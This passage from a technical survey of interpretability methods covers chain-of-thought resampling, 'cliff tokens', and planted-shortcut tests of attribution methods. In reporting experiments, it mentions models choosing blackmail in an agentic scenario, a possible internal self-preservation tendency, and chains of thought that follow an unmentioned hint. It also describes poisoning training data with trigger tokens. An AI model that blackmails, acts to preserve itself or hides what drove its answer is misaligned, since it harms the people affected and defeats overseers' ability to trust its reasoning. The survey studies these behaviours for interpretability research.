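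| Receiver-head attention | The whole text | Which sentences do later ones attend to? |
| Blocking attention, or AttriCoT | All the other text | Does the later text, as written, depend directly on this part? |

Researchers can also write a replacement sentence by hand, but this can understate a sentence's effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the blackmail chains. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail. They fitted poorly with the surrounding text, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the models generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

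### When one token changes the answer

Resampling also works on individual tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers one token at a time, substituted each likely alternative and generated 30 continuations from it. Some of the decisive tokens were names or numbers, as one would expect, but in one school mathematics problem the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The researchers found at least one abrupt change in 27% of the GSM8K problems.

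Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, studied seven small models on 230 mathematics problems, 100 of them from MATH. They generated 64 continuations after every token and recorded the share that reached the correct answer. They called a token a *cliff token* if this share dropped after it by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, in practice at least 0.18. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 solutions.

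In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was factorizing 1,092 and wrote a "7" where it needed a "3". Most continuations from before that digit reached the correct answer, but most from after it did not. To test these cliff tokens, Ko and colleagues took incorrect solutions and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. On the MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the correct answer 54% of the time from before the token and 27% from after it. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 45% and 34%.

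A cliff token doesn't have to be a mistake, and the model can recover from it. On one competition problem, Qwen3 4B's chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the arithmetic error. After the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its working, the chance rose to 0.80. About a third of the solutions with a cliff token ended in the correct answer.

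Many cliff tokens are probably sampling noise, however. Ko and colleagues classify some as *deterministic*, meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Nearly all the continuations generated before such a token would contain it anyway. If $q$ is the token's probability, then

$$P(\text{correct before})-P(\text{correct after})\le 1-q.$$

The true drop at a deterministic cliff token is therefore less than 0.01, far below the 0.18 threshold for a cliff token. Deterministic tokens make up 48% of Qwen3 8B's cliff tokens and 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's, which may help explain why the fresh continuations showed a smaller effect for Qwen. Testing hundreds of tokens per solution will produce some large drops by chance. *Forking Fast* (2026) warns that, with few samples, noise can look just like a real change of course.

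The other cliff tokens have better support. Training Llama 3.1 8B to avoid deterministic cliff tokens left its accuracy on GSM8K at 82%. Training it to avoid cliff tokens that were the most likely option but far from certain raised accuracy to almost 85%.

### Tokens and sentences on the same problems

The two approaches seem to give different accounts of how models solve MATH problems. At the sentence level, plans and changes of direction matter most and calculations matter less, but at the token level, a single digit in a calculation can ruin the solution.

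Both results can be true, because the sentence-level result is an average over many calculations. Most calculations come out the same each time the model repeats them, so the average importance is low even if a rare mistake is decisive. Ko and colleagues also looked only for drops in the chance of success, while the sentence scores include changes in either direction, including recoveries that begin with "Wait".

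A decisive token can also be part of a decisive plan. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the planning sentence in the base-16 problem, three of the five alternatives they list began "Let me try converting the". The two that continued with "number" led to the correct answer, and the one that continued with "first few digits" led to a wrong one. A token-level analysis would attribute the correct answer to "number", while a sentence-level analysis would attribute it to the plan. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the branching points on a set of competition problems came during or right after a key reasoning step.

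Ko and colleagues also compared the chance of success on the same solutions only at the ends of chunks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. They found 41% of the cliff tokens with chunks of 4 and 35% with chunks of 32, which are about the length of a sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They conclude that larger units miss sharp drops followed by a quick recovery. But a drop caused by noise would also vanish at the next measurement, so some of the missing cliff tokens may not have been real. The share found changes little with chunk size, which suggests that lasting drops are visible at any of these sizes.

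For most purposes, it is therefore better to start with sentences. An analyst can resample at each sentence, then go token by token through the few where the chance of success changes most. This could miss a drop and recovery within one sentence, but such a drop has little effect on the final answer. Searching every token is worth the extra computation when the aim is to find the exact slip in a calculation.

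### What the text can show about the computation

If replacing a sentence changes the answer, the sentence influenced what the model did next, but may not describe the computation that produced it. Wei and colleagues separate two questions that researchers both call faithfulness: whether written steps contribute to the answer, and whether they represent the model's hidden computation. Their method addresses only the first.

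A chain of thought can also carry the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the opening sentences of each chain to a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the chain 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

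The researchers conclude that the hint slightly influences many small choices throughout the chain. Across all their chains, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Some of the gradual rise is unavoidable, though, because they chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much the hint adds. A score for each sentence would not have revealed the hint, since no sentence mentions it.

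The same caution applies to the blackmail result. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed the models' behaviour, which is good evidence that writing them down didn't cause the blackmail. But the result doesn't rule out an internal tendency towards self-preservation that affects the plan directly.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the computation. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer or none. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning gave no way to derive the number the model returned. Some described the work without doing any arithmetic, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. An analyst could still score every sentence in such a chain, but would have to intervene on the network's activations to find out where the number came from. Labels for what the analyst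 finds in the activations need testing too, as the supposed reasoning features did.

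## Look for shortcuts with more than one kind of unit

If an explanation shows no shortcut, either the model doesn't use one or the chosen units can't express the one it uses. These cases are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model because nobody knows in advance what the model relies on. Researchers can instead plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model learned it, and check which explanations reveal it.

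### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out this test for text classifiers.

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token whose presence decides the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut at random positions, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. Add the copies to the real training data, making it 20% larger.
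3. Train one model on this mixture and a second model of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
4. Give both models a test set in which every example contains the shortcut. The first should get nearly everything right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the top-scoring tokens belong to the shortcut.

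The fourth step establishes the correct answer. The BERT models trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7% on these test sets, which shows that they learned the shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance accuracy and shows that nothing else in those texts predicts the label.

The study used three types of shortcut, all built from invented tokens:

- *Single token*: A means one label and B means the other.
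- *Token in context*: A and B have these meanings only if a third token, C, is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: A and B are both in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the last two types, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model couldn't rely on a single token. They measured precision, the share of top-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut. They counted the top token for the first type and the top two for the others. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews.

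| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask tokens as reference input | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Three methods look equally good at finding single-token shortcuts and differ only on shortcuts made of two tokens. The methods in the first and last rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each token's numbers into one score. Bastings and colleagues think this difference explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found planted single tokens only 12–13% of the time on another set of film reviews.

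The ranking of methods doesn't carry over to other models. On an LSTM trained on the same reviews, the gradient with the L2 norm still found every single-token shortcut, but its precision was only about 0.5 on the other two types. An analyst should run the test on the same kind of model as the one being audited, ideally more than once, since these results come from one trained model per setting.

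The plain gradient's success is also surprising because it showed a strong position bias on BERT in the experiment with random labels. Perhaps a planted token that perfectly determines the label has a large enough effect to outweigh that bias. If so, the gradient may do worse on weaker, more realistic shortcuts.

### Why highlights can't show that order matters

A precision of 0.96 on the ordered pair means the highlights nearly always pick out A and B, but they don't show how the model uses the two.

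Suppose one model outputs 1 when token A comes before token B, −1 when B comes before A, and 0 when either is missing. A second model outputs 1 whenever both are present, in any order. On a text where A comes first, A and B each have a Shapley value of ½ in both models, so highlighting tokens by Shapley value gives identical results. Treating the pair as one unit also gives the same value, 1, in both models. Swapping the two tokens distinguishes the models, because the first model's output changes from 1 to −1 while the second's stays the same.

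Looking at many texts can suggest when to try a swap. If A and B are the top two tokens both in texts the model labels positive and in texts it labels negative, their presence can't decide the label, but their order or something else nearby might.

Real shortcuts can have this property too. As Bastings and colleagues point out, "3", "out", "of" and "10" don't indicate a negative review if they are far apart or in a different order.

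### Actor names as a shortcut

Invented tokens that always predict the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences, then put one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones. Each planted name replaced an existing name of the same gender. They trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews and tested it on about 10,000 others, each with its original name and with each of the two planted names.

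With the planted names in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, the average accuracy of four trained models was:

| Test reviews | Name linked to positive reviews | Original name | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Even when the names were in 0.1% of training reviews and matched the usual label only 80% of the time, the wrong name lowered the model's accuracy by about 4 points.

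Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by replacing a planted name with a random one of the same token length and patching activations from one run into the other. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects: 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11), 10.10 and 10.6. The first MLP block had a large indirect effect through these heads. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks retrieve information about the actor and that the heads then carry it to the position where the model predicts a label.

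To test this, they gave the model a random name and replaced the activations along this route with those from a run with the name linked to negative reviews. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 after they switched off the heads that most strongly favoured a label. Switching off these heads changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point.

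The researchers then turned these heads into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). The score of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_h A_{h,i}\,D_{h,i},$$

where the sum covers heads with a strong effect on the label. $A_{h,i}$ is how much attention head $h$ pays to the token from the end of the prompt, and $D_{h,i}$ is how far the information it would copy from the token favours one label over the other.

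Names usually have several tokens, so the researchers scored each name by taking either the sum or the maximum of its token scores, ignoring signs. They ran 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the name linked to negative reviews and once with a random name, and checked how well the scores separated the two.

HTA and LIME separated planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients. They were about equally good at giving the planted name the higher score, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. Summing scores usually worked well for HTA, and taking the maximum was sometimes better for the other two methods, but the choice had only a small effect. HTA also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

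This test is easier than a real search because it compares names only with other names. An analyst who doesn't already suspect names would need the planted name to stand out from every other word in the review. HTA also has an advantage, since its design came from studying this shortcut in this model. For rarer planted names, the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names, and more parts of the network contributed to the effect.

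### Shortcuts without a fixed wording

A model can also learn to associate a whole topic with a label. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier whose training reviews mentioning food were mostly positive. It labels a complaint about a Thai steak as positive, even though none of the training reviews mentioned Thai steak.

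They had ChatGPT label which reviews mentioned concepts such as food, music or style, and compared the classifier's accuracy with and without each concept. If $a_1$ is accuracy on positive reviews and $a_0$ accuracy on negative ones, the bias for concept $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Bias}_C=\bigl(a_1^{\text{with }C}-a_1^{\text{without }C}\bigr)-\bigl(a_0^{\text{with }C}-a_0^{\text{without }C}\bigr).$$

For example, suppose a mention of music raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 92% to 85%. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points, so the model is more likely to predict "positive" when a review mentions music. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

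DistilBERT trained on ordinary IMDB reviews had a bias of 12.1 points for music, 3.7 for acting and 2.5 for comedy. These figures could partly reflect other differences between reviews that mention these concepts and reviews that don't. Changing the training data gives better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues removed every restaurant review that mentioned food and wasn't positive from the training data, the bias for food on the same test reviews rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points. Most concepts followed this pattern, but the bias for music fell to 8.3 points after similar filtering, which makes the original 12.1 harder to interpret.

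They then tested whether a few words were responsible for the bias. For eight concepts with some bias, they masked the ten words most closely associated with each concept and retrained the model. The average size of the bias fell only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and for two concepts it rose. Adding generated reviews to balance the labels for each concept reduced the average to 2.7.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned more than a link between a few words and a label. That is a fair reading, but their measure for picking the ten words favours rare ones. The list for shoe size included "9m" and "8w", so masking the listed words probably left most mentions of size in place. A longer list of common words might have removed more of the bias.

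*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants both words and concepts as shortcuts and groups them by how they become linked to the label. In one group, the label determines which token appears in the text. In another, the link exists only because of how the training examples were selected, as in the filtered restaurant reviews. The test data reverse the link, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes.

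### Patterns that a program can check

In natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers often answer "yes" simply because the two sentences share many words. This shortcut is not a topic, and no single word in either sentence represents it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a different unit, a pattern written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns. The researchers use statistical tests to keep only the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes.

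On a large inference dataset, this process selected ten patterns, including three kinds of word overlap and negation in the second sentence. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data.

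Patterns also captured cues that a list of single words missed. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults. The ten selected patterns included references to six of the eight demographic groups that annotators had marked. Most of these groups can be named in one word, so single words could have expressed the cue, but the insults ranked higher.

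When a text contained several of the patterns, the editing model usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on each pattern's own effect. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that patterns of this kind can't describe a topic or a style.

Indirect evidence suggests that token scores pick up something about word overlap. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, used Integrated Gradients to find the three highest-scoring tokens in each example. They trained BERT to give similar predictions when those tokens were masked, masking them more often in examples that seemed to depend on a shortcut. Accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, rose from 62.4% to 68.6%. But someone who read the three tokens in each example wouldn't learn that overlap was the problem, and the extra training may have helped for other reasons.

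### When the cue isn't on the list

An analyst who works with named concepts may leave out the one that matters. An experiment on images suggests that the listed concepts can still give a warning. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures a concept's effect by finding and hiding the part of an image that shows it, then recording the change in the model's output.

To test the method, they added a coloured block to training images, with a different colour for each class. They trained 11 classifiers, with the block in 0% to 100% of the images in steps of 10%. As the share rose, the classifiers relied more on the block and did worse on images without it. If the method works, the average credit it gives to real concepts, such as parts of a face, should fall along with accuracy on images without the block.

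The correlations for Hide and Seek were 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. For TCAV, they were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. None of three versions of a method that fits a simpler, concept-based model to the classifier's outputs gave a positive correlation on both datasets.

A fall in credit shows that something has replaced the listed concepts but doesn't identify it. An auditor can see the fall only by comparing the model with others, and usually has just one. The method works only for concepts that occupy a place in the image, so it can't measure lighting, for example. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same would happen with text.

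### Removing a gender cue through learned features

Researchers can use learned features to find shortcuts without first listing the ones they suspect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to repair a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Gender was a perfect shortcut because every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so no training example could show that it was the wrong cue.

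Their method, SHIFT, first finds the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, it found 67. A person then reads the texts that activate each feature, checks which output tokens it affects, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender, and switched them off. One of these features promotes words associated with women in biographies of women.

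The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is the classifier's accuracy when scored against the person's gender instead of their job, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
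| Based on named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Without 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of balanced data. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This comparison may underrate neurons, because many of the ones they tried were not activations taken just after a nonlinear function, the kind Arora and colleagues later found to be the better choice.

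The experiment is strong evidence that features can separate gender from profession in this model, but weaker evidence that people would discover an unknown shortcut this way, because the researchers already knew gender was the cue to remove.

Later benchmarks mostly test removal, not discovery. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and scores an SAE by

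$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{before}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the balanced set and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that removing features works as well as having balanced data. By this measure, the results in the table come to 0.86 for SHIFT, 0.69 for named concepts and 0.44 for neurons.

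*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which a program chooses the features by their contribution to a second classifier trained to predict gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead tries removing between 1 and 200 of the features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Both methods need gender labels, so a good score doesn't show that anyone could have found the shortcut without them.

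Simpler methods are possible when labels are available, so *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with the classifier based on named concepts and with a linear classifier trained directly on the SAE features, in three language models. The linear classifier helps to show how much of the benefit comes from the features themselves and how much comes from tracing a circuit through them.

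### Which units find which shortcuts

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment with this unit found this type of shortcut in a model known to use the shortcut. "Refuted" means the unit failed a test or can't express the shortcut. "Untested" means none of the experiments described here settles the question.

| Shortcut | Token or word | Phrase | Checkable pattern | Named concept | Learned feature |
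|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Shown: planted tokens | Untested | Shown: negation | Untested | Untested |
| Phrase | Shown: parts of a name or rating | Shown: actor names | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Order | Refuted: finds the tokens but not their order | Untested | Untested, though code can express order | Untested | Untested |
| Overlap between texts | Untested, with indirect evidence from masking | Untested | Shown | Untested | Untested |
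| Topic or style | Refuted for lists of ten words | Untested | Refuted: can't express it | Shown: food | Untested |

Gender in the biographies doesn't fit neatly into any row. Like a topic, it can be expressed in many wordings, but pronouns and first names account for much of it. SHIFT shows that learned features can find this kind of cue, which is some reason to expect them to find topics too.

More than half of the table is untested, so an analyst can't choose one unit and assume it covers the rest. A reasonable search starts with words, which take little effort to check, then adds patterns to find shortcuts based on order and overlap, and concepts or learned features to find those based on topic. Planting one shortcut of each type in a copy of the training data would show which searches work for the model in question.

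### When units disagree

Two explanations that use different units can differ because regrouping changed the arithmetic, because one unit can't express the cue, or because the explanations answer different questions. Finding an edit for which they predict different results is more useful than counting how many explanations support each answer. The count doesn't help because several explanations may miss the same thing.

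One review that Eshuijs and colleagues examined criticises the acting and ends with "Rating: 4/10". The researchers hadn't planted anything in it. LIME scored "vampire" highest, Integrated Gradients scored "annoy" highest, and HTA scored "10" highest. The first two methods measure the effect of tokens on the final output, while HTA follows what certain attention heads copy from each position.

These results are compatible. The review contains several complaints, so removing the rating might leave the prediction negative even if the heads read it. GPT-2 processes text from left to right and first has both numbers at "10", so the high score there probably belongs to the phrase "4/10" and doesn't show that "10" is a negative word.

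Four edits would help to settle what the classifier uses.

| Edit | If the output becomes clearly more positive | If it hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| "4/10" to "9/10" | The rating matters | The heads read the rating, but it has little effect on this prediction |
| "4/10" to "4/5" | The two numbers work together, so the phrase is the right unit | The model may rely on "4" alone, or may not have learned ratings out of five |
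| "4/10" to "nine stars out of ten" | The concept of a high score matters in more than one wording | The shortcut may be limited to ratings written as digits |
| "vampire" to "doctor" | "Vampire" counted against the film | LIME's score may be noise, or a reaction to the gap left by the missing word |

The analyst should repeat these edits on many reviews before drawing a conclusion about the classifier. If "9/10" and "nine stars out of ten" both raise the output, the concept is a better unit than the phrase for deciding what to remove from the training data. The phrase still correctly explains this one prediction.

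### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat the analysis needs more than the name of the method. In the planted-token test, changing only how the gradient method combined its numbers moved precision from 0.99 to 0.41. An analyst should state:

- the exact model, tokenizer and texts, including any prompt template
- the output that the scores explain, which parts of the input could receive credit, and what stayed fixed
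- how the text was divided into units, and whether unit scores came from adding, averaging or taking the largest token score, with or without signs
- what replaced a missing unit, or which reference input the method used
- the method's settings, such as the number of altered texts or steps along the path, and how much the scores varied between runs
- for learned features, the SAE, its layer and its training seed, together with who judged the features and what those people saw
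- the results of any planted-shortcut test, including both accuracy checks and the methods that failed
- the edits used to confirm a shortcut, how many a person checked, and how often they changed the output.

Papers should report shortcut frequency as a count as well as a percentage. Eshuijs and colleagues give their usual shortcut frequency as 0.03%, or 72 reviews, but 72 of their 24,862 training reviews is 0.3%. The count lets a reader catch the error, which matters because a tenfold difference in frequency changes how strongly the model relies on a name.

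An analyst should also list the types of shortcut that the chosen units couldn't have revealed. After a search that used only word scores, an accurate conclusion is "we found no shortcut in single words, and did not test order, overlap or topic" rather than "the model uses no shortcuts".
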